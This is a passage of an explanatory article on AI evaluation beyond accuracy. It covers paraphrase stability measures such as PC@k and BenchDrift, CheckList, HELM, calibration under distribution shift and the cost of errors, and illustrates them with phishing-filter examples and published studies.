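# Evaluating AI systems beyond accuracy: semantic stability, traceable inference and the cost of errors

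## What an accuracy score leaves out

The accuracy of an AI system is the share of test cases it answers correctly. Most benchmarks report accuracy first, and it is usually the first thing worth knowing. But a hospital or a bank also needs to know whether the answer changes when someone words the question differently, whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, whether anyone can check the reasons behind an answer, and how much damage wrong answers do. Researchers have developed tests for each of these. The terms "semantic stability", "traceable inference" and "the cost of errors" refer to some of these tests rather than to a single standard one, and their usage varies from paper to paper.

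### Classifiers, language models and benchmarks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into "phishing" (messages that trick the reader into giving away passwords or money) and "legitimate". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model, which is more general, as a box that takes in text and generates text. The generation is probabilistic, so the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs. A language model can also act as a classifier, as when someone pastes in an email and asks for a one-word verdict.

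To test either kind of system, people use a test set, which is a collection of inputs whose right answers (the labels) they already know and which they keep out of the system's training. A benchmark is a test set that a research community shares, together with a rule for turning results into a score (the metric). As Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, researchers reuse one fixed test set to compare systems, and the metric reduces performance to a single number for a leaderboard.

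An accuracy score depends on more than the model and the questions. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, compared results for the language model Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their run gave 63.9%, one public leaderboard gave 47.9% and another gave 62.8%. Some gap is to be expected, because they ran a compressed version of the model on a sample of 1,000 questions. On a different test, the official software could not pick out answers that models had put in bold type or mathematical markup, so the team had to rewrite that part. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call an evaluation pipeline an instrument because its inputs, its way of running the model and its grading logic all affect the result.

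A testbed consists of test items, controlled variations on them, metrics and a test procedure. A metric is a formula for scoring the results, such as accuracy, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of items. A testbed for email filters might include five rewordings of every message and mail from two different years, and apply several metrics to the results.

### Two filters with the same score

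Suppose a company tries out two filters on the same 1,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. Each filter makes 50 errors.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 900 legitimate emails | 10 | 40 |
| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Filter B catches 90 attacks and A catches 60, but B also raises more false alarms. Of the 70 emails A flags, 60 are attacks (86%), compared with 90 of the 130 that B flags (69%). The 95% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, since a program that let every email through would score 90%. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) make a similar complaint about other headline figures. They say an "11% hallucination rate" is rarely reported with an explanation of what it is 11% of, for whom, or under which conditions.

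Breaking the errors down by type, as the table does, recovers some of the lost information at no extra cost. The company would need new tests to answer the following questions.

An accuracy score does not measure semantic stability, the degree to which a system gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. Suppose someone rewrites all 1,000 emails without changing what any of them means. Testers call each new version a meaning-preserving variation, because the correct answer stays the same. Filter A now gets 30 emails wrong that it had right before, and 30 right that it had wrong. Its accuracy is still 95%, but 60 verdicts have changed for no good reason. Each such change is a wording flip. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions about images of tissue samples had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems, although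 between 8% and 23% of the answers changed.

An accuracy score also leaves out how reliable a filter's confidence is. Many filters attach a confidence score to each verdict, and the company may want to act on it, for example by sending every doubtful email to a person. Answering only when confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstaining or passing the case on, is called selective prediction. It depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the verdicts given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. A filter that is well calibrated on this year's mail may not be on next year's, when attackers have changed their methods and customers their habits. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use.

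An accuracy score can also miss semantic drift, which is a change over time in what inputs or labels mean, or in how a system responds to the same meaning. An email that asks the reader to scan a QR code might be ordinary one year and a typical attack two years later, or the company might decide that aggressive marketing now counts as phishing. In both cases the score would stay at 95% because the test set keeps its old labels.

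Suppose filter B blocks an email and an employee asks why. One possible reply is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It might give the most weight to a link. If that weight shifts to the greeting when someone corrects a typo elsewhere in the message, the employee has learned little. Attribution stability is the degree to which attributions stay the same under changes that should not matter. Another possible reply is a record showing that the filter looked up the sender's address, found that it was registered two days earlier, and raised the risk score. Inference traceability is the degree to which people can follow an output back through the recorded steps to the evidence that produced it. Either reply can look convincing and still be wrong about the filter. Faithfulness is whether a stated reason or citation reflects what determined the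 output.

Finally, some errors do more harm than others, but accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm the same. A cost matrix, a table that gives the loss from each combination of true class and chosen class, can weight them differently. Even among the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

### Which properties need correct labels

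Labels are expensive because people have to produce them, so it matters which of these properties a company can measure without them. Semantic stability needs no labels, since the test compares a system's answers with each other. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, point out that anyone can add such a test to an existing benchmark without new labels. Attribution stability works the same way. Traceability and faithfulness also concern how the system reached an answer, whether or not it was right, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence the answer traces back to supports the conclusion. Measuring drift sometimes requires labels. A company can compare this month's emails and verdicts with last year's without them, but it needs fresh labels to find out whether the meaning of "phishing" has changed. Measuring calibration and the cost of errors always requires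 at least a sample of the correct answers.

Stability is easy to measure, but consistent answers can still be wrong, so a stability figure needs an accuracy figure beside it. In one of Flouro and Chadwick's examples, a small language model was asked which planet is the largest in ten different wordings. Its answers varied among Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others. After compression, the same model was much more consistent, but six of its ten answers were that the largest planet is the sun.

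### CheckList and what followed

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the idea of testing without labels to 1998, when T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for ordinary software. A tester may not know the right output for an input but often knows how the outputs for two inputs should relate. For example, a tester can check that a program that squares numbers returns the same result for 7 and −7 without knowing what that result should be.

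In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied this thinking to language software with a method called CheckList. It is a form of behavioural testing, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or typos, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline, and the system fails if its output changes. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message must not make the system rate it as more positive. Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled text.

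Models with similarly high accuracy scores can fail at very different rates on a particular kind of sentence. BERT and RoBERTa, two research models that rated text as positive or negative, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. On simple made-up sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The 84.8% depends entirely on the pattern the testers picked, so it doesn't measure how often users would have met failures, but the faults were real. Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial product of this kind, and the team found many bugs it had not known about, even though the product had already been through extensive testing.

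Those models and their failure rates are out of date, but the method is still in use. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, gathered 191 relations of this sort from the literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, all since superseded. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 of the reported failures by hand and found that only about 62% were true faults. In the other cases, either the rewording had accidentally changed the meaning or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be about 11%, which suggests that a label-free failure rate can be much too high when nobody has checked the failures. *SANE* (2026) presents an AI system that designs such tests for language models that grade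 other models' answers.

### HELM and what followed

HELM, which Liang and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022, covered more ground than CheckList, which tested particular behaviours in depth. HELM combined 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations and ran 30 models under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios.

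Liang and colleagues applied several metrics to the same tasks, so they could see how the metrics related to each other. Accuracy and calibration had no fixed relationship. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likeliest continuation of a text, but with better calibration on a set of elementary science questions. Accuracy and robustness mostly rose together, with some bad exceptions. One model's score on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team introduced disturbances such as typos.

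A year later the project dropped both measurements from *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). It left out calibration because many newer models did not expose their probabilities, and the disturbances because robustness scores had tracked accuracy so closely. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because HELM scored robustness as worst-case accuracy. A question counted only if the model answered every version of it correctly. A model that gets few questions right must therefore also score low on robustness, so part of the correlation follows from the definition, and we can learn little from it about how many answers change when questions are disturbed.

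In 2025, *HELM Capabilities* reduced the design further, to five scenarios with one score each and an average of the five scores. HELM has taken no new evaluations on its leaderboards since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Its multi-metric approach continues in offshoots for images, audio and medicine, and in newer suites by other groups. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites HELM as an inspiration for its twelve metrics. The paper applies them to 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 and finds that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed.

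### The same words in different papers

These works use terms differently, so comparing them takes care. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, across repeated runs of the same prompt, from perturbation stability, across prompts that differ in irrelevant details. Only the second resembles semantic stability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "non-determinism rate" for the share of questions on which a model gives at least two different answers across paraphrases, although a fully deterministic program could also answer paraphrases differently. Flouro and Chadwick use "hallucination" only for instability under paraphrase, while most writers use it for a made-up fact. Some papers use "drift" for answers that change with the wording, but in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) it covers a change in the version of a hosted model or a dataset.

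These differences can reverse a finding. Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Filter A has 95% accuracy both before and after rewording because its 30 flips in each direction cancel out. It would score a perfect 1 for prompt robustness even though rewording changed 60 of its 1,000 verdicts.

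## Semantic stability when the wording changes

Comparing accuracy before and after rewording misses flips between right and wrong answers that cancel out, as filter A's did. Testers count these flips by comparing a system's answers to several wordings of the same question. Flouro and Chadwick call their measure paraphrase consistency, or PC@k, where k is the number of paraphrases.

### Paraphrase consistency

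The tester writes k paraphrases of a question, collects one answer to each, and works out what share of the paraphrases received the most common answer:

$$PC@k(x)=\frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}$$

Here x is the question, $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase number i, and the numerator is the size of the largest group of matching answers. Semantic stability, as a number, is the mean of PC@k over all the questions in a dataset. Suppose a language model answers ten wordings of each of three questions:

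| Question | Answers | PC@10 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 (7 times), 1990 (2), 1961 (1) | 0.7 | 70% |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney (10) | 1.0 | 0% |
| How many moons does Mars have? | two (4), one (3), none (3) | 0.4 | 40% |

The model's semantic stability is (0.7 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7, and 37% of its thirty answers are right. Its most stable answer is wrong every time, because the capital is Canberra.

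The idea behind PC@k is older than its name. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, describe earlier work that measured sensitivity to prompts with the variation ratio, a statistic they credit to Freeman (1965). The variation ratio is one minus PC@k, the share of the most common answer.

With ten paraphrases, PC@k cannot fall below 0.1, or below 0.5 if there are only two possible answers. A program that answered ten wordings of a yes/no question by flipping a coin would score 0.62 on average. Flouro and Chadwick suggest that a system with a semantic stability between 0.6 and 0.9 may be acceptable for high-risk uses under human oversight, as long as someone tests its accuracy separately. The coin-flipping program's average score falls within that range. Any stability figure therefore needs to be compared with its noise floor, the value that chance or repetition alone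 would produce.

Semantic stability is also different from agreement with a source. A model that summarises a contract might give the same wrong deadline however the user words the request. Flouro and Chadwick use "faithfulness" in the common sense of agreement with a source document, which is different from whether a stated reason reflects what determined the output.

Repeatability is a separate property. A system is repeatable if it gives the same answer when it receives exactly the same text twice. Because language models generate text partly at random, Flouro and Chadwick use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. Without it, a tester could not tell whether an answer changed because of the new wording or by chance.

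### More stable and still wrong

In Flouro and Chadwick's largest-planet example, compression raised the model's PC@10 from 0.20 to 0.60, and the most common answer was "the sun". The compression method removes some of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) in stages and trains the rest to imitate a larger model.

The paper's headline result is that removing 32% of the parameters raised semantic stability from 23.8% to 55.9%. But on two separate sets of 50 questions, stability rose only from 0.296 to 0.316 for maths problems and fell from 0.440 to 0.232 for factual questions. The paper does not reconcile these numbers with the headline result. Flouro and Chadwick also have a commercial interest in the method, which they are developing at the company SparseTech and describe as "patent pending". So the case that compression makes models steadier is weak. The planet question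 is a single example, but that is enough to support the more modest claim that a model can become steadier and stay wrong.

### How BenchDrift works

PC@k ignores whether a change of wording helped or hurt. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, track this with a program called BenchDrift, which they built at IBM Research. It takes a benchmark problem through four steps:

1. A language model acting as the generator rewrites the problem in several ways.
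2. A second model, the validator, checks whether a reader who saw only the new version would arrive at the original answer. The program discards versions that fail. For example, "30 minutes" may become "half an hour", but "8 days" may not become "72 hours".
3. The target, which is the model under test, answers the original and all the surviving versions.
4. A judge, also a language model, marks the answers. It accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

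There are four kinds of rewording. Linguistic ones change the phrasing or style, for instance from active to passive voice. Referential ones change names, units or the form of values. Pragmatic ones change the tone or setting, for instance by presenting a sum as a problem a farmer or detective needs to solve. Structural ones reorganise the problem, for example by laying it out like a computer program or breaking it into smaller questions. The project's code page, *BenchDrift*, gives the simplest example, in which a model solves "What is 15 + 25?" but fails on "Calculate the sum of 15 and 25".

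Thakur and colleagues call a change in correctness "drift"; it is the same thing as a wording flip. A problem counts as a negative flip if the target got the original right and at least one other version wrong. It counts as a positive flip if the target got the original wrong and at least one other version right. With both as percentages of all problems, two more figures follow:

- Best = reported accuracy + positive flips
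- Worst = reported accuracy − negative flips

Best is the share of problems the model solved in at least one wording, and Worst is the share it solved in every wording. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a reported accuracy of 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Positive flips added 5.8 points, giving a Best of 99.2%, and negative flips subtracted 55.2 points, giving a Worst of 38.2%.

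The study covered eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, all free to download, and sampled 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Besides GSM8K, these were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MATH-Hard, which has harder maths problems. After validation each problem had 20.2 new versions on average. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between best and worst averaged 74.7 points. These are the GSM8K results, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

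| Model | Reported | Worst | Best | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 56.8 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 55.2 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% | 60.0 | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 71.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 63.8 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 45.6 | 94% |
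| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 88.6% | 46.6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 88.8% | 43.6 | 91% |

Some rewordings caused many more errors than others. Breaking a problem into smaller questions made the models fail on 48.9% of the problems they had originally got right, while adding blank space made them fail on 11.7%. The order of difficulty was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between two models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Thakur and colleagues roughly measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its original answer. After rewording, the models failed on 38.1% of the problems they had got right with the lowest confidence, and on 18.5% even of those they had got right with the highest.

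### Are strong models more dependent on wording?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models on a benchmark depend most on its wording. Rewording produced a net gain for weak models and a net loss for strong ones, and the net loss (losses minus gains) had a correlation of 0.98 with reported accuracy.

Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model with a high score has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If rewording makes half of any model's right answers wrong and half of its wrong answers right, a model with 90% accuracy loses 45 points and gains 5, while a model with 20% accuracy loses 10 and gains 40. Both are equally sensitive to wording, but the first model's accuracy falls by 40 points and the second's rises by 30.

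Dividing the losses by the number of right answers removes this effect, and on GSM8K it reverses the conclusion. The two strongest models lost about 60% of their right answers, and the three weakest lost more than 90%. On MMLU the models lost between 71% and 88%, a narrower range.

*Same Question, Different Answers*, by a team at the University of Maryland, also points the other way. The team tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems, including GSM8K. Six of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and differ mainly in size. The smallest of the six got 62.7% of the original GSM8K problems right and 22.2% right in every wording, a loss of 40.5 points. The largest went from 94.2% to 67.9%, a loss of 26.3 points. The stronger model therefore lost less in percentage points as well as in proportion to its original score.

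Thakur and colleagues' claim that a high score from a single wording tends to overstate robustness is better supported. Phi-4 scored 93.4%, but most of those answers would fail in at least one other version. This is a separate claim from saying that strong models are more fragile than weak ones.

It is also unclear how well the GSM8K results separate strong models from weak ones. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% in the BenchDrift study and 93.2% in the Maryland study. Both scores are for problems in their original wording, though on different samples, so the gap probably comes from something else in the set-up, such as the instructions, the limit on answer length or the marking. The gap is several times larger than any change in average accuracy from rewording GSM8K in the Maryland study.

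### The worst case depends on how many versions there are

The worst-case score cannot rise as testers add versions of a question, and it may fall, because each version is another chance to fail. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it answers the original and 20 more versions correctly is 0.95 to the power of 21, or about 34%. This model would have a lower worst-case score than Phi-4, although someone who asked it a question once would get a correct answer 95% of the time.

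Real answers are not independent, since some problems are harder than others in any wording. Even BenchDrift's mildest rewordings also turned more than a tenth of right answers wrong, compared with the 5% failure rate in this example. So the calculation does not fully explain the results, but it does show that worst-case figures are hard to compare between studies with different numbers of versions. For GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, BenchDrift found 38.0% and the Maryland team, with about eight rewordings per problem, found 66.9%. The kinds of rewording also differed, so the number of versions may explain only part of the gap.

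Thakur and colleagues' data show how much the number of versions matters. With all the versions, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. Testing a single version chosen at random identified only 30% of those problems, while testing five identified 74% and testing ten identified 93%.

Best has the opposite problem. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing on 21 versions would produce at least one right answer 99.8% of the time. All eight models had a best case between 89.6% and 97.0% on MMLU, but these scores are poor evidence of the "hidden capability" that Thakur and colleagues see in positive flips. The Maryland team uses the same kind of measure but defends it by arguing that its questions need a free-form answer, which a model is very unlikely to guess. That is a better argument, though it is less convincing for maths problems whose answers are small whole numbers.

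BenchDrift's three figures do not include average accuracy over all wordings. The Maryland team reports this average, and it drops much less than the share of problems answered correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems right, 89.7% on average over all wordings, and 70.0% in every wording. For a person who asks once, 89.7% is the most relevant figure, provided that the rewordings resemble how people write.

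BenchDrift's code page describes its rewordings as the ones "most likely to reveal model brittleness", which is sensible for finding faults but makes them a poor sample of ordinary requests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability, and argues that reliability tests have to specify the users and the conditions of use, including how users vary their wording. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time on plainly worded questions and 50% of the time on questions laid out as computer code. If 2% of a bank's customers write their questions as code, overall accuracy will be about 93%. If the users are programmers and half of them do, it will be 72%.

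### Repeat runs and faulty rewordings

To attribute a flip to the wording, a tester should know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. The natural control is to send the original wording 21 times and calculate Worst from those answers. Thakur and colleagues instead collected one answer per version, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to 0. This removes deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary because a server that handles many requests at once can round its calculations slightly differently each time. The Maryland team also relied on deterministic decoding.

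In the BenchDrift results, the version with added blank space is the closest thing to a control. It made 11.7% of right answers wrong, although no word had changed. Users could still reasonably complain about those failures, but they have little to do with how a question is phrased. The failure rates for rewordings therefore look more meaningful the further they are above 11.7%.

Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. Thakur and colleagues' main example is about the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 solved the original and three rewordings, but replied that there was not enough information when the generator turned the problem into a series of questions. The paper prints only part of this version, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the validator made a mistake. Breaking problems into questions was also the most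 damaging rewording in the study, so those versions in particular would be worth checking by hand.

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the validator or the judge with human opinion, and nobody else has. They repeated the study with other language models in these roles, and the tested models kept almost the same order of fragility, but the average rate of negative flips fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. About a quarter of the flips therefore depended on which models wrote, checked and marked the versions.

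The Maryland team asked people to check about 1,250 of its rewordings. On GSM8K, the checkers agreed with the automatic filter 92.4% of the time. Even with that level of agreement, a few faulty rewordings can affect a worst-case score. If 7.6% of rewordings were faulty and the faults were spread at random, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty rewording, though not every fault would change the answer.

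When the team added a stricter filter, agreement rose to about 97.7%. It then recalculated how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across rewordings. The rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B, a weaker model. Faulty rewordings seem to make up a larger share of the measured instability in strong models, which is another reason to doubt that strong models are the most fragile.

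### Is the problem in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from how they score answers. A program that looks for "(B)" may mark "The answer is option B" as wrong, so a new prompt that changes only how the model presents its answers can lower the score. Flouro and Chadwick's maths result may have this weakness, since they attribute the original model's low stability to variation in its answer formats.

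Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and then with a language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's score under the automatic rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across instructions, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

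Automatic rules cause problems when they reject correct answers because of their form, but not all of them do this. For the MATH benchmark, the researchers used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the language model's.

This is a serious objection to studies that report large swings in average accuracy, but it has less force against studies that count flips. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the answer format, not the questions. They also measured stability mainly by the spread of average accuracy, which can be tiny while many individual answers change in opposite directions. In their own human check, annotators marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 sets of instructions, and the model was either right every time or wrong every time on only 73% of the questions. The share ranged from 88% on short factual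 questions to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, but it also means that more than a quarter of the questions flipped at least once when people did the marking.

Another way to answer the objection is to use questions with no free text to interpret. The closest example in the Maryland study is its maths problems, where the software reduces each answer to a number and treats 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. Models still gave both right and wrong answers to between 15% and 48% of the GSM8K problems. Differences in phrasing or notation are therefore unlikely to explain most of the flips, although scoring errors are still possible because the software first has to find the number in the model's reply.

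### Humanity's First Exam

The models in these studies are well behind the best systems of late 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 newer models from leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into families of four closely related questions.

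The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of question variants counted as solved only if the model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all models.

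Some of this drop, too, comes from the stricter way of counting. The consistent score, called "family pass⁴", requires four successes out of four. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will succeed four times out of four 88.5% of the time, which is not far from 85.8%. The drop still shows how the errors were distributed. If they had come from a few families that a model could never solve, the consistent score would have stayed close to 97%. Instead they were spread over many families that the model could usually handle, so a user would have difficulty predicting where the next error will occur.

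Humanity's First Exam repeats its questions, unlike BenchDrift, but it does not test semantic stability alone. Its variants are closely related but not equivalent in meaning, and its consistent score combines the effects of changing the question and asking again. Each family of variants started from one question, which the researchers kept only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries. The failure rates are therefore higher than for easy questions picked at random.

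Across the 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Among the 12 representative models charted, the most consistent scored 92.4% and the least consistent 18.6%. All 12 could solve at least 98.5% of the families in one of four tries, so the weaker models had nearly the same best case but much less stable results. Models have made significant progress on the test in the last six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Google is now running a public competition, open until December 15, to find everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

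### Making answers more stable

In the Maryland study, larger models and models that reason at length before answering were more consistent across wordings. Qwen3-8B solved every wording of 72.8% of the GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode on, and 62.3% with it off.

The team also had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. On hard factual questions, this gave six out of seven models more right answers, but in most cases it also gave them more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while its wrong answers rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which made it less useful unless a wrong answer is hardly worse than no answer.

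## Confidence when the data change

Selective prediction usually relies on a system's confidence, which developers tend to check on data similar to the training data. Whether the results still hold after a distribution shift depends partly on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift takes several forms, and a fix for one can fail for another. In the table, X is the input (an email), Y is its correct label (phishing or legitimate), and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of a label given the input.

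| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, $P(X)$ | The label probabilities for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | The company expands into Spain and half its mail is now in Spanish, but any particular message is as likely to be phishing as before. |
| Label shift | The share of each class, $P(Y)$ | What the inputs in each class look like, $P(X \mid Y)$ | Phishing rises from 10% to 30% of all mail, but the attacks are of the same sort as before. |
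| Concept shift | The label probabilities for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Possibly the mix of inputs | The company hires an outside payroll provider, so messages asking staff to log in on that provider's site, once a sure sign of phishing, are now legitimate. |

Label shift alone can make a filter's confidence inaccurate. When 10% of the mail was phishing, 86% of filter A's flags were right. If phishing fell to 1%, the filter would flag about 6 attacks and 11 legitimate emails in every 1,000, and only 35% of its flags would be right. If it still assigned its flags 86% confidence, it would be far too confident, even though neither the filter nor the attacks themselves had changed.

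### Measuring confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$ECE=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|acc_b-conf_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and $acc_b$ and $conf_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in a prediction and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

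$$Brier=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a filter makes 200 predictions at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 25 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24 |

The ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of 0, or 0.10. The Brier score is 49 / 200 = 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 the filter would get by outputting 0.5 every time. Some papers sum the squared differences over all classes, which gives a Brier score between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. A small ECE should be compared with its noise floor, because even a perfectly calibrated system rarely scores zero on a limited sample.

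A risk-coverage curve shows whether confidence is useful for selective prediction. Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, keeping only the 0.9 group gives 50% coverage and 30% risk, while keeping everything gives 100% coverage and 35% risk. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. The filter's AURC is about 0.32, compared with 0.35 for a random order and 0.07 for a perfect order, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Its confidence therefore helps little in deciding which emails to pass to a person.

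Good calibration would not fix that. The filter got 130 of the 200 predictions right, so if it stated 65% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the errors. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) make this point in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They also point out that any adjustment that keeps predictions in the same order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, even if it changes the calibration. Halving every confidence score is one such adjustment.

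### Why a check on familiar data is not enough

Calibration depends on the data as well as the system, as filter A's flags show, but many methods for correcting it don't account for changes in the data. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled examples, and a number above 1 lowers the model's confidence. If the model is right less often on new data, the number stays the same, and the model's confidence may not fall.

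Unlabelled new data cannot always reveal the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with two imaginary worlds. In terms of the email filter, suppose a new kind of message arrives and every example looks the same to the filter. In one world 25% of these messages are phishing, and in the other 75% are. Both worlds have the same old labelled mail and the same new unlabelled mail, so any method must give the same probability of phishing in both. That probability will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

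A developer therefore needs either labels from the new data or an assumption about how the data changed. The proof does not show how often calibration fails in practice, which has to be measured in experiments.

Ovadia and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2019. According to Herzog and colleagues' summary, the quality of confidence scores fell as the shift in the data grew stronger, even where accuracy was still acceptable. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer systems in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*. They report that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift.

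They compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on nine datasets of satellite and aerial images. Four datasets were for classifying whole images, and five were for labeling every pixel. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. Then they added sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths, and artificial cloud in the four whole-image datasets.

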